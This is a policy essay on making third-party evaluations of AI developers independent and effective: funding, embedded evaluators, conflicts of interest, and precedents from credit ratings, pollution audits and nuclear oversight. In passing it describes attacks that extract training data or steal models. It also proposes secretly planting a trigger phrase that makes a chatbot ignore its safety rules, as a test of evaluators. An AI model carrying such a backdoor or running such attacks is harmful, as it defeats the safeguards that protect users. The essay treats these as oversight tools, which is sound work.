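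Software companies faced this problem earlier, and many now publish rules for reporting security flaws and pay people who find them. Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024) reports that many speakers at an October 2024 workshop agreed that AI researchers need similar legal and technical protection, known as a safe harbour. One speaker, Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind, described attacks that made a model reveal personal information from its training data, and others that stole part of a commercial model. Such work exposes real weaknesses, but on a company's servers it can look the same as a criminal attack. Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 2)* (2024) reports that Deb Raji, who has worked as an AI auditor, listed the lack of protection against retaliation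 among the main barriers to audits.

In a safe harbour, Corvane might promise not to sue or suspend anyone who tests in good faith, stays away from other customers' data, and reports a dangerous flaw privately before publishing it. Corvane could reasonably ask for the private report, because a published method for obtaining weapon instructions would help criminals until Corvane fixed the flaw. The promise needs a fixed limit on the private period, such as 60 days, so that Corvane cannot delay publication indefinitely.

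A criminal could claim to be a researcher, so Brundage and colleagues propose to protect only people who follow established good practice. They also want to avoid a gap in which nobody is liable for harm. But strict conditions could exclude the amateurs who find many flaws, and a developer that accredits researchers itself is again choosing who may evaluate it. An outside body should therefore decide who qualifies. Even then, uninvited researchers usually see only the public product, so they will complement evaluators with inside access, not replace them.

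### How redaction weakened a frank report

METR's work at Anthropic shows what an evaluator can do with much better terms. Over about 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR had unprecedented access to internal data and interviewed staff, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. While Anthropic's chief executive was calling for a slowdown, METR published its unwelcome finding that the company's AI development was speeding up.

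Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the missing material. According to METR's account, reproduced in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed much of the evidence that METR considered most informative. METR added a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, and conceded that the public had to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal. Zvi notes that the redactions covered the analysis of bottlenecks, which might have helped readers judge whether the acceleration would continue.

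Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, gave the company's reasons for the redactions in a post quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could have given other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would have increased the risk that worried METR. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

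The argument about a roadmap is strong, and an evaluator concerned about rapid AI progress might well have removed some of the same details. But Anthropic also benefited commercially from its decision, and outsiders can't separate the two motives. It would help if a second evaluator, chosen by neither side, read the full report and stated publicly whether the redactions were necessary and whether the remaining text gave a fair impression. METR's right to describe what was missing was valuable in any case, because without it readers could have assumed that the report had little evidence to begin with, when in fact its best evidence had been removed.

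### The embedded arrangements of autumn 2026

On 18 September 2026, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic described its arrangement to take in METR staff, whom it compared to resident bank examiners. OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Anthropic had already engaged the consulting firm Accenture, which also does other business with Anthropic.

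| Condition in the Forum's letter | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Access equal to that of highly privileged employees | Employee-like access for six METR staff | Work within a scope agreed with each assessor |
| Several organisations with different expertise | Other evaluators get less access and weaker rights to publish | Four organisations |
| Publication, subject only to time-limited redactions on listed grounds | No veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions | Independent publication; OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

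Anthropic's terms are stronger on publication, at least for METR. The letter would allow redactions only to protect intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security and public safety. "Confidential information" could cover much more, because a company can mark almost any internal document confidential, including an embarrassing one. It is also unclear what "narrow" means. The redactions in METR's earlier assessment were extensive, though McCandlish described that assessment as separate from the embedded work.

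OpenAI can only request a delay, but even a requested delay can keep customers from learning about a flaw before launch. Suppose Corvane's assessor finds a serious flaw ten days before a launch, and Corvane asks it to wait 30 days before publishing. If the assessor agrees, customers learn about the flaw 20 days after they start using the product. An agreement should therefore bar delaying publication past the release date, unless publishing would help attackers, in which case the launch should wait as well.

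The advantage of OpenAI's use of four organisations is breadth. They can disagree with each other, and OpenAI would find it harder to dismiss a conclusion they all shared. But their separate scopes could leave gaps. If one assessor covers deceptive behaviour and another covers hacking, perhaps nobody will ask who approved the release. The four could close such gaps by comparing their scopes and publishing a list of what none of them covers.

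### Closeness and dependence

Resident bank examiners work for the state, and a bank cannot remove them because it dislikes a report. METR's staff are at Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to have them. They depend on the company for accounts, data and further conversations, and they work every day with people who may become friends. Bak-Coleman's point about future access therefore applies more strongly to an embedded evaluator, which could lose a place that took months to arrange.

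The record so far is better than this suggests. METR criticised Anthropic's February risk report in May and still received deeper access in August. METR's November report then gave the public reason to think that a safety threshold had been crossed. This is good evidence that METR will publish serious criticism while it depends on a company's cooperation. But METR may still have softened or dropped other criticisms, and Anthropic's wish to look open before its share sale may not last.

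The AI Evaluator Forum asks for protection against retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that continues even if a report is unflattering. Access needs similar protection. Corvane could agree to host its evaluators for two years, and to end the arrangement early only if it publishes its reasons and its independent directors approve. The evaluators could also log every request for data or interviews, with Corvane's answer, and publish the number of refusals every three months. Outsiders would then probably notice if the company slowly reduced access.

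### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

Embedded evaluators also depend on employees being willing to talk to them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesperson cited violations of policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Korbak and Balesni said they believed they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators. According to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and that he replied that talking to METR was the job.

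OpenAI rejects that interpretation. It told the Associated Press that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", and said publicly that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. METR was one of the four assessors it announced a month later, which suggests that OpenAI was not trying to end their relationship. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to evaluators.

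Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher can have a legitimate reason to talk to an evaluator and still send it a file that company rules protect. To judge the accounts, an outsider would need to know what the three shared and what OpenAI's rules allowed at the time. Even if OpenAI was entirely right about the violations, employees who are unsure what they may share will tend to tell evaluators less, and the evaluators may never learn what they missed.

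Corvane could reduce this problem with a written rule, agreed before any evaluator arrives. The rule would let employees answer any question within the evaluation's scope and share any document outside a short list of exceptions, such as customers' files. An employee in doubt could ask a named officer, who would have to answer within two working days and record every refusal. If Corvane wanted to discipline someone over contact with an evaluator, its independent directors would first have to review the case and hear from both the evaluator and management.

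## Separating evaluators from the companies that pay them

An evaluator with good access and a firm right to publish may still go easy on a developer whose money it needs. Suppose Corvane pays Lindmoor, an invented evaluation company, $2 million a year to test Corvane's chatbots. In this issuer-pays arrangement, the company being assessed chooses and pays its assessor. The term comes from finance, where a bond issuer usually pays for the bond's credit rating.

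### Credit ratings before 2008

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled mortgages into securities and paid credit-rating agencies to grade them. A bank that didn't get the top grade, AAA, from one agency could go to another (Kalkar, Chowdhury et al., 2026, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*). As a result, securities full of risky mortgages carried AAA grades, which investors relied on until the housing market collapsed.

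A bank can get an inflated rating by shopping around even if every agency is honest. Suppose each of three agencies has a 20% chance of mistakenly rating a bad security AAA. If their mistakes are independent, a bank that consults all three and publishes the best grade has a 49% chance (1 − 0.8³) of getting an AAA. Competition makes this worse because strict agencies lose customers.

The crisis alone doesn't prove that fees distorted the ratings, since the agencies may have misjudged house prices. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites two studies with more specific evidence. Griffin and Tang found that one agency's internal surveillance team judged complex debt securities more accurately than its business-oriented ratings team, and that the difference between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades.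 Strobl and Xia compared two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

### The price of an honest report

Suppose Lindmoor finds a serious flaw in Corvane's chatbot. If it reports the flaw, there is a 50% chance that Corvane will drop its $2 million contract, an expected cost of $1 million. If it writes a lenient report instead, there is a 5% chance that someone will find out and Lindmoor will pay a $5 million penalty, an expected cost of $250,000. Lenience is $750,000 cheaper, and would stay cheaper until the chance of a penalty reached 20%.

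Two reforms could change this. An outside body could assign evaluators at random, which might cut Lindmoor's chance of losing the contract to 5%. The remaining 5% allows for some pressure from Corvane behind the scenes. A second evaluator could recheck many of Lindmoor's reports without warning, which might raise the chance of a penalty to 30%.

| Arrangement | Expected cost of an adverse report | Expected cost of a lenient report | Cheaper choice |
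|---|---|---|---|
| Corvane chooses; few rechecks | $1 million | $250,000 | Lenience, by $750,000 |
| Corvane chooses; frequent rechecks | $1 million | $1.5 million | Honesty, by $500,000 |
| Random assignment; few rechecks | $100,000 | $250,000 | Honesty, by $150,000 |
| Random assignment; frequent rechecks | $100,000 | $1.5 million | Honesty, by $1.4 million |

Either reform seems to be enough alone, but each is fragile. If developers choose their evaluators, a harsh report on Corvane may also drive away Lindmoor's other clients. A 25% chance of losing another $4 million would add $1 million to Lindmoor's expected loss from an honest report, making lenience more profitable again despite the rechecks. Under random assignment with few rechecks, Corvane could make lenience more profitable by offering Lindmoor a $200,000 consulting contract. With both reforms in place, it would have to offer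 more than $1.4 million.

Lindmoor also has to be able to pay the penalty. If the firm has only $1 million, a $5 million fine costs it no more than a $1 million fine would. Even under random assignment, a 5% chance of bankruptcy would then cost it less than an honest report. Losing the right to evaluate any developer may deter a small firm better.

### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo and colleagues tested a similar combination of reforms on real auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state had required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, though the other rules looked strict. Auditors needed technical qualifications, had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports. Plants reported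 paying about 24,000 rupees per audit, but proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors probably did not take all the measurements they reported.

The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator and included all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They used a random draw to place 233 plants under a new system for 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 kept the old one. The new system had four parts:

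- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, about $900, which covered the measurements and a modest profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically within two weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the rechecks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so average pay stayed the same.

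Near the end of the second year, the researchers also had the colleges recheck a sample of plants under the old system, without telling the auditors in advance. At these plants, 73% of the auditors' readings for airborne particles fell between 75% and 100% of the legal limit, low enough to pass without looking suspicious. When the colleges rechecked, 19% of readings fell in that range and 59% were over the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant.

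The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some false reporting continued, as 39% of particle readings were still just under the limit, compared with 14% in the rechecks. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the plants the researchers had assigned to them. This suggests that the incentives changed the reports, not that more honest firms had joined the new system.

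Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants. The reduction was mainly in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference. Capping the highest 1% of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11, although Duflo and colleagues give reasons to believe those readings were genuine.

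The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions and often remained over the limit. These plants were also the most likely to be punished severely if their pollution was reported honestly. When the regulator's own inspectors found pollution above ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in more than 70% of cases, compared with under 10% for readings less than one and a half times the limit.

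The experiment tested all four parts together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply under the new system just as accuracy pay began, which is some evidence that the pay helped, but something else could have changed at the same time. Duflo and colleagues estimate the cost at around $1,300 per plant and, more tentatively, the benefits at $7,300. They also warn that the effect might weaken after two years, for example if the people doing the rechecks began to collude with the auditors.

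### What would work for AI evaluators

Random assignment, central payment, unannounced rechecks and adequate fees don't depend on anything specific to pollution. The fee must be high enough to pay for the work, or even an honest evaluator will do it carelessly. The method of detecting false reports could also be used for AI. Suppose a developer must add safeguards to any model that scores at least 50 on a biology test. If one evaluator's scores for 30 models cluster between 45 and 50, while a second evaluator's scores for the same models range from 20 to 80, the first may be falsifying scores to keep models under the threshold.

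Paying for accuracy is much harder to copy in AI evaluation. The auditors and the colleges measured the same pollutants at the same outlets with the same equipment, so a large, consistent gap between their readings was good evidence of false reporting. But two honest AI evaluators might get dangerous instructions from a chatbot in 5% and 40% of their attempts because one of them is better at attacking it. Paying evaluators to agree with a recheck could therefore penalize the better one.

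Planting a flaw would test an evaluator against a known right answer. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical contract in which the person paying secretly changes something and checks whether the agent reports it. Kalkar and colleagues similarly suggest hiding proficiency tests among evaluators' routine work. An outside body could secretly train a copy of Corvane's chatbot to ignore its safety rules whenever a prompt contains a particular odd phrase, then see whether Lindmoor finds and reports the flaw. Few people at Corvane could be told, because any of them might warn Lindmoor. An evaluator that regularly fails to report planted flaws is either careless or lenient, though one that finds them may still miss real flaws.

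Gujarat also had plenty of auditors. Forty-two firms worked there in the first year, and together they were willing to do more assigned audits than the new system offered. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes outside checks on AI, told NPR that only a few dozen organisations worldwide evaluate AI. Far fewer could test whether a model could help with biological weapons. If only three firms qualify, Lindmoor can expect to draw Corvane about one year in three, so it still has a reason to stay on good terms with Corvane. Each new evaluator would also have to learn how Corvane's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year where learning about a client is expensive, and that would suit AI too.

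The audits in Gujarat mattered because a regulator could shut a plant down. Honest reports about AI might have much less effect if nobody has comparable power over developers.

### Ties that are not fees

An evaluator can refuse all payment from developers and still depend on them. METR is funded by donations, does not accept money from AI companies and bars donations from employees of the leading ones. But it uses "significant free tokens", which means developers let it run their models without paying the usual charges. METR has admitted, NPR reports, that free computing power and work with unreleased models give it an incentive to keep "a cordial relationship with AI companies". If a developer gave an evaluator $500,000 worth of free use, withdrawing it could hurt the evaluator as much as cancelling a contract of that size. A central fund could pay for this use. Until one exists, evaluators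 could publish what their free access would cost at normal prices.

METR has also described how such dependence affected its work. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models so it could assess whether AI agents might start operating without human knowledge or permission. The companies had no right to approve the public report, but each could withdraw silently before approving the use of its confidential information. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company took part and then withdrew.

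METR writes that its need for strong working relationships influenced both this exit option and its reluctance to contest redactions. It stands by its conclusions, but it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

A careful evaluator would in any case leave out claims it couldn't defend. But it might drop weak criticisms and keep equally weak praise, producing a flattering report in which no sentence is false. A reviewer with no ties to the companies could check for this by comparing the drafts with the final version. Avoiding comparisons between companies is harder to justify, because customers and officials often need to know which company is doing worse.

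Personal ties are harder to remove. METR disclosed that it works in Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some AI companies' staff, and that some people directly involved in one evaluation had close personal relationships with employees of AI companies. Its policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where possible and disclose the rest, weighing the skills it needs against the potential for bias.

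Job moves create a similar problem. A Lindmoor researcher who hopes to work at Corvane next year has a reason to be agreeable now. Lindmoor could require staff to report job talks and leave the project immediately. It could also make them wait a year before joining a company they had assessed. The waiting period would make evaluation a less attractive career, though, and the field already struggles to recruit.

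Shares are easier to deal with because ownership is recorded. If a researcher kept $2 million of Corvane stock from an old job, and a critical report would lower the price by 5%, she would lose $100,000 by writing it. Kalkar and colleagues endorse a rule against evaluating a company in which the evaluator or their immediate family directly holds shares. Apollo Research, another evaluator, already excludes staff from evaluating companies in which they have a financial interest, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025).

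Donations also create conflicts of interest. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, some critics doubt that METR is independent, because it has links to people who work for Anthropic or have invested in it. One of them is David Sacks, who used to advise the White House on AI. As METR describes it, its ban on donations covers AI companies' employees but not their investors. METR names many of its donors but doesn't list how much each one gives. A foundation that supplied 60% of Lindmoor's income could have as much influence over it as a large customer. Evaluators that rely on donations should therefore publish each major donor's share of their income and any large stakes those donors hold in AI companies.

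Apollo Research takes the opposite approach and generally asks its clients to pay a fair market price. It refuses payments that depend on the outcome, and grants or investments from clients outside the contract. These rules prevent hidden favours but don't solve the issuer-pays problem. Lindmoor's $2 million contract doesn't depend on a good result either, yet an honest report still puts the next contract at risk.

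### Accenture's two relationships with Anthropic

Accenture has a much larger commercial interest in a company it evaluates. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) and Accenture announced the Accenture Anthropic Business Group, which helps companies adopt Anthropic's Claude models, and said about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude. Nine months later, Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that Accenture would also test Anthropic's models and safeguards from inside the company. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads this work. Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in it over five years.

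If Faculty found a dangerous flaw in Claude, publishing it could hurt the part of Accenture that sells help with Claude. According to NPR, the two companies' press releases did not mention this potential conflict. In its letter on embedded evaluators, published on the day of the announcement, the AI Evaluator Forum called for evaluators to have no "other significant commercial business" with AI developers, a condition Accenture does not meet.

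Anthropic also pays for the evaluation. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic chose to fund Accenture directly because the work was urgent, and that it thinks the money should eventually come from "pooled or government sources". That is a reasonable argument for a temporary arrangement, but Anthropic gave no date for ending it.

Accenture has some protection against pressure from Anthropic because it has many other clients. It could survive losing Anthropic's business more easily than a small nonprofit could survive losing its only major client. It had also announced a similar business partnership with OpenAI a few days before its partnership with Anthropic, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025), and it will evaluate other developers, as ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator”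 partnership* reports. But working for both OpenAI and Anthropic protects Accenture only from favouring one over the other. It still earns money when businesses adopt AI, so it has a reason to be lenient with both.

None of this shows that Accenture has softened a finding. Accenture could reduce that risk by keeping Faculty's budget, bonuses and promotions separate from its sales of Claude services, and by publishing its income from both relationships. Anthropic argues that Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI will improve the evaluations. That may well be true, but Faculty could draw on that knowledge without sharing in the profits.

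### A shared outlook and scarce expertise

Some critics think evaluators and developers are too alike in their beliefs. Kalkar and colleagues cite the Center for Democracy and Technology's observation that many evaluators have "much cultural or social entanglement" with AI companies' employees and think about AI risk in similar ways. This could produce a "monoculture" in which evaluators have the same blind spots as the developers they evaluate.

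Unlike fees, shared beliefs don't always make evaluators lenient. An evaluator convinced that AI could cause a catastrophe may be stricter than a neutral one when testing for that danger. The greater risk is that nobody tests for anything else. Kalkar and colleagues object that current plans for independent verification organisations (IVOs), official bodies that would check AI systems, concentrate on catastrophic risks and neglect more common harms. A team that spends six months testing whether a model could escape human control may never test whether the model treats disabled job applicants fairly. Kalkar and colleagues have an interest here too, since two of them run a project that develops tests of AI in everyday use. Their objection is still fair, and readers can check it by listing the questions evaluators ask.

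The usual reply is that expertise is scarce. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British safety consultancy and has worked on nuclear safety, told NPR that evaluators need real expertise, so they will probably have crossed paths professionally with developers' staff. Someone who has never worked with a frontier model may not know where to look for problems. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, responded that academics, government agencies and civil society can also evaluate AI.

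A shortage of qualified evaluators is a good reason to tolerate some ties to the companies, but it doesn't make those ties harmless. The shortage is also worse for some tasks than others. Only a few specialists can judge whether a model could help make a virus more dangerous, whereas thousands of employment lawyers and statisticians could help test a hiring tool.

Kalkar and colleagues want neutrality to be an explicit professional requirement, meaning that evaluators may hold views about AI but must not start with a preferred finding. They concede that political and ideological conflicts are harder to identify than financial ones and that the best remedies need more research. One option is to hire two teams, one that expects Corvane's chatbot to be dangerous and one that doubts it. Before testing, the teams would agree on which results would change their minds. Afterward, each would have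 to explain any result it hadn't expected.

### Four ways to separate payment from control

Kalkar and colleagues propose that AI companies pay for evaluations through a central fund but have no say in who does them. Each part of the plan prevents one form of capture but still allows another.

| Design | How it would work | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory fees | A law makes companies pay in advance, on a sliding scale | Companies can lobby to keep the fees too low for thorough work |
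| Separate fund administrator | A body that neither companies nor evaluators govern collects and spends the money | Companies can try to influence who runs it |
| Assignment by a third party | The administrator selects a qualified evaluator for each job | Companies can try to shape the selection criteria or challenge strict evaluators |
| Ban on selling advice | Evaluators may not sell advice or repairs to companies they assess | Evaluators can profit from a company's success in other ways |

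Compulsory fees have a long record in other industries. Since 1992, American drug companies have paid fees that fund the government's review of their products. Kalkar and colleagues also point to the board that oversees auditors of US public companies, which the audited companies must fund. This precedent is limited because the fees pay for supervising auditors, and each company still hires its own auditor. A closer precedent is Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which can appoint an expert to review a financial firm at the firm's expense.

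AI also has few large developers. If five companies supplied nearly all of the fund's money and one refused to pay, evaluations could stop for months. Kalkar and colleagues therefore want the law to require a reserve and to make unpaid fees enforceable.

Without a law, developers could still fund evaluators through a trust. Meta set one up for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about removed posts, and committed an initial $130 million over six years that it could not take back. But the board depends on Meta for further payments. An evaluator funded this way would become less independent as its money ran out.

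The fund administrator would become the most valuable target for influence. Companies could not vote on contracts, but Kalkar and colleagues would let them give technical advice on what to ask of bidders. Corvane might recommend that bidders have three years' experience inside a leading AI company, which would exclude nearly everyone except former colleagues. Publishing this advice would let rival evaluators object to it.

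Evaluators would submit plans, and the administrator would choose among the qualified evaluators by rotation or competition, whereas assignment in Gujarat was random. This makes it easier to match skills to the job but gives the administrator more discretion. A random draw among qualified bidders would keep most of the benefit and remove most of the discretion. Companies could challenge an evaluator only for a documented conflict of interest or lack of qualifications. The administrator should publish each company's challenges, which would soon reveal any company that objected to every strict evaluator.

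The ban on selling advice is modeled on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which bars US financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. The ban would stop Lindmoor from finding a flaw and then charging Corvane to repair it. But it might not cover the help with Claude that Accenture sells, because the buyers are Anthropic's customers, not Anthropic. The ban should therefore also cover any significant business that depends on the assessed company's products, including business done by the evaluator's parent company.

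Under the plan, evaluators would be paid as they completed agreed stages of the work, with no reward for a favourable result or for finding more failures. This avoids an incentive to exaggerate, but an evaluator could complete every stage without looking very hard for problems. To guard against this, an oversight body would review some finished evaluations, including a random selection, and the fund would reserve money for repeating tests when there were documented reasons to do so. Gujarat's auditors faced a stronger check, because any reading had a 20% chance of being repeated, whether or not it looked suspicious. The fund should also repeat a random share of evaluations, since nobody will have a reason to recheck a skilfully lenient report.

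Developers and evaluators could try out these reforms before making them permanent. For example, several developers could agree to 80 evaluations over two years, each on a model with a planted flaw. The developer would choose and pay the evaluator in a random half of them, and a central fund would do both in the other half, using the same pool of firms. If evaluators reported the flaw in 20 of the 40 developer-paid evaluations and 32 of the 40 fund-paid ones, the gap would be 30 percentage points, about three times its standard error. With only ten evaluations in each half, the same gap would be about one and a half times its standard error and could easily be due to chance.

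## Attaching consequences to commitments and results

An independent evaluator can publish a serious flaw on time and still change nothing. Suppose Lindmoor reports that Corvane's new chatbot gave usable instructions for growing a dangerous pathogen in 6 of 200 attempts. The report will prevent harm only if somebody has to act on it. In an interview for Rubio-Licht's *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology says that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". Her list of tools includes a duty to fix what the testers find.

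### How a finding changes a decision

A finding is much more likely to change a decision if the system sets a threshold in advance, names a decision-maker, requires a response by a deadline, imposes a delay or restriction until the company fixes the problem, and penalizes false statements.

Suppose Corvane has all five. In January it published a rule against releasing any model that gives such instructions in more than 1% of an outside evaluator's attempts. On 1 June, Lindmoor sends its result of 3% to Corvane's chief safety officer and to a regulator at the same time. The rule stops the launch planned for 10 June. The officer has 14 days to explain in writing what Corvane will do. Engineers retrain the model, and Lindmoor tests it again with new prompts. One of 600 attempts succeeds, so Lindmoor can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.8%. The officer approves the release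 on 12 July, and the system card reports both results. If Corvane had claimed in the card that no attack ever succeeded, the regulator could have fined it.

Now suppose Corvane has none of these parts. Lindmoor sends the same result to the product team. Nobody has defined an acceptable rate, so the team compares Corvane's 3% with a rival's 4% and decides there is no problem. Three managers each assume another will reply to Lindmoor. Corvane launches on 10 June without breaking a promise or telling a clear lie. Its system card says that outside experts tested the model and that their feedback "informed our safeguards".

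A threshold does little if the company can decide that it doesn't apply. In August 2025, xAI published a framework that barred the deployment of any model that lied more than half the time on the MASK honesty benchmark. According to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, a week later xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and argued that the threshold did not cover coding models. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex after rating its hacking ability "High". OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards might not appear to meet its framework's standard, but called the wording ambiguous. Two outside analysts disagreed, and nobody had the authority to settle the question before the release.

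Somebody outside the company therefore has to resolve disputes. Kalkar and colleagues propose sending technical disagreements to a panel of other qualified evaluators and keeping unresolved problems visible in the record. After a repair, the evaluator would retest the model and check that the repair had not caused new faults. Kalkar and colleagues also want "insufficient evidence" to be a valid result, so that a developer can't avoid a bad finding by withholding information. At Corvane, that would work only if such a result also stopped the launch.

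Automatic delays will sometimes hold back a safe model. If Corvane's true rate were 0.5%, half the permitted level, the rate measured in a test of 200 attempts would still exceed the 1% threshold about one time in twelve. This risk justifies guaranteeing Corvane a quick retest, but it doesn't justify letting the company ignore the first result.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

Companies could voluntarily adopt all these parts except the penalties, which they would have to impose on themselves. The American chemical industry's experience suggests how much the lack of outside penalties matters.

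In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The chemical industry's main American trade association later set up Responsible Care, a programme with codes of practice on matters such as pollution and plant safety. Every member had to adopt the codes, but members assessed their own progress, and the association had no explicit penalties for those that fell short.

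Andrew King and Michael Lenox examined the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used the yearly reports on toxic releases that plants had to file with the federal government, covering more than 3,000 plants between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each plant's releases with an estimate of what a plant of its size and line of business would normally release, so that large plants and plants in dirty lines of business wouldn't automatically look bad. They then compared how quickly members and non-members improved.

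Members improved no faster than non-members, and there was some evidence that they improved more slowly. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were also more likely to join. Emissions were falling across the industry, so a member could truthfully advertise a reduction that would probably have happened anyway. King and Lenox concluded that effective self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions.

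Companies chose whether to join, so members may have differed from non-members in ways the data did not capture. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for this in two studies published in 2013. They estimated that membership raised plants' toxic pollution by about 16% but reduced accidents by about two-thirds. One plausible explanation is that an explosion damages the company's own plant, while pollution mostly harms other people. If so, an AI industry code without sanctions might do more to protect developers' models from theft, which developers already want to prevent, than to protect the public from harm.

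### The nuclear operators' institute

Self-regulation has a better reputation in nuclear power. American operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, a few months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, and every operator joined. Roughly every two years, a team that includes staff from other operators inspects each plant and rates it. INPO keeps its reports confidential but shares the ratings with the operators' chief executives. A poor rating is embarrassing in front of peers, and it also costs the operator money because the industry's mutual insurer considers the ratings when it sets premiums.

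Joseph Rees describes the institute's hardest early case in his book *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). INPO had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, with little effect. In March 1987 the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner's leadership a damning assessment, and the chief executive soon left. Peer pressure had much more effect once the regulator had closed the plant.

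Emergency shutdowns became much rarer at American plants after 1980, but it's hard to say how much INPO contributed. Every operator had joined, so there was no comparison group, and the regulator was tightening its own rules at the same time. INPO also missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through nearly the full thickness of part of the reactor's lid, although both INPO and the government had been inspecting the plant.

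| Condition | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | Each company checks itself | Inspectors, including rivals' staff | The company and evaluators it invites |
| Effect of one company's disaster on the others | Bad publicity | Possible closure of every plant | Possible regulation, but also a chance to win customers |
| Competition | Strong | Weak, since most early members had local monopolies | Very strong |
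| Price of a poor result | None set by the programme | Higher premiums and embarrassment before peers | Usually only bad publicity |
| Government power behind the programme | Pollution law, not linked to the codes | A regulator that can close a plant | The EU can withdraw a model; no American state can do so on safety grounds |

Frontier AI is closer to Responsible Care than to INPO on most of these conditions. An AI institute modelled on INPO could copy its inspections within a year or two, but not the weak competition that made it easy for nuclear operators to share their failures with one another. The insurer and the regulator are easier to copy than that, and the Peach Bottom case suggests that the regulator matters most.

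### What the laws require

Several laws now back safety frameworks with government sanctions. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish a framework and follow it. Neither requires an independent audit (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Illinois has added that requirement, and the European Union has gone further on enforcement.

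| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and its code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to follow one's own framework | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 2028 | Yes, for companies that sign the code |
| Outside checks | None required | None required | Yearly audit, from 2028 | The code calls for outside evaluation, with exceptions |
| False statements | Banned | Banned | Banned | Fines for misleading the European Commission |
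| Power to stop a model on safety grounds | No | No | No | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall it |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
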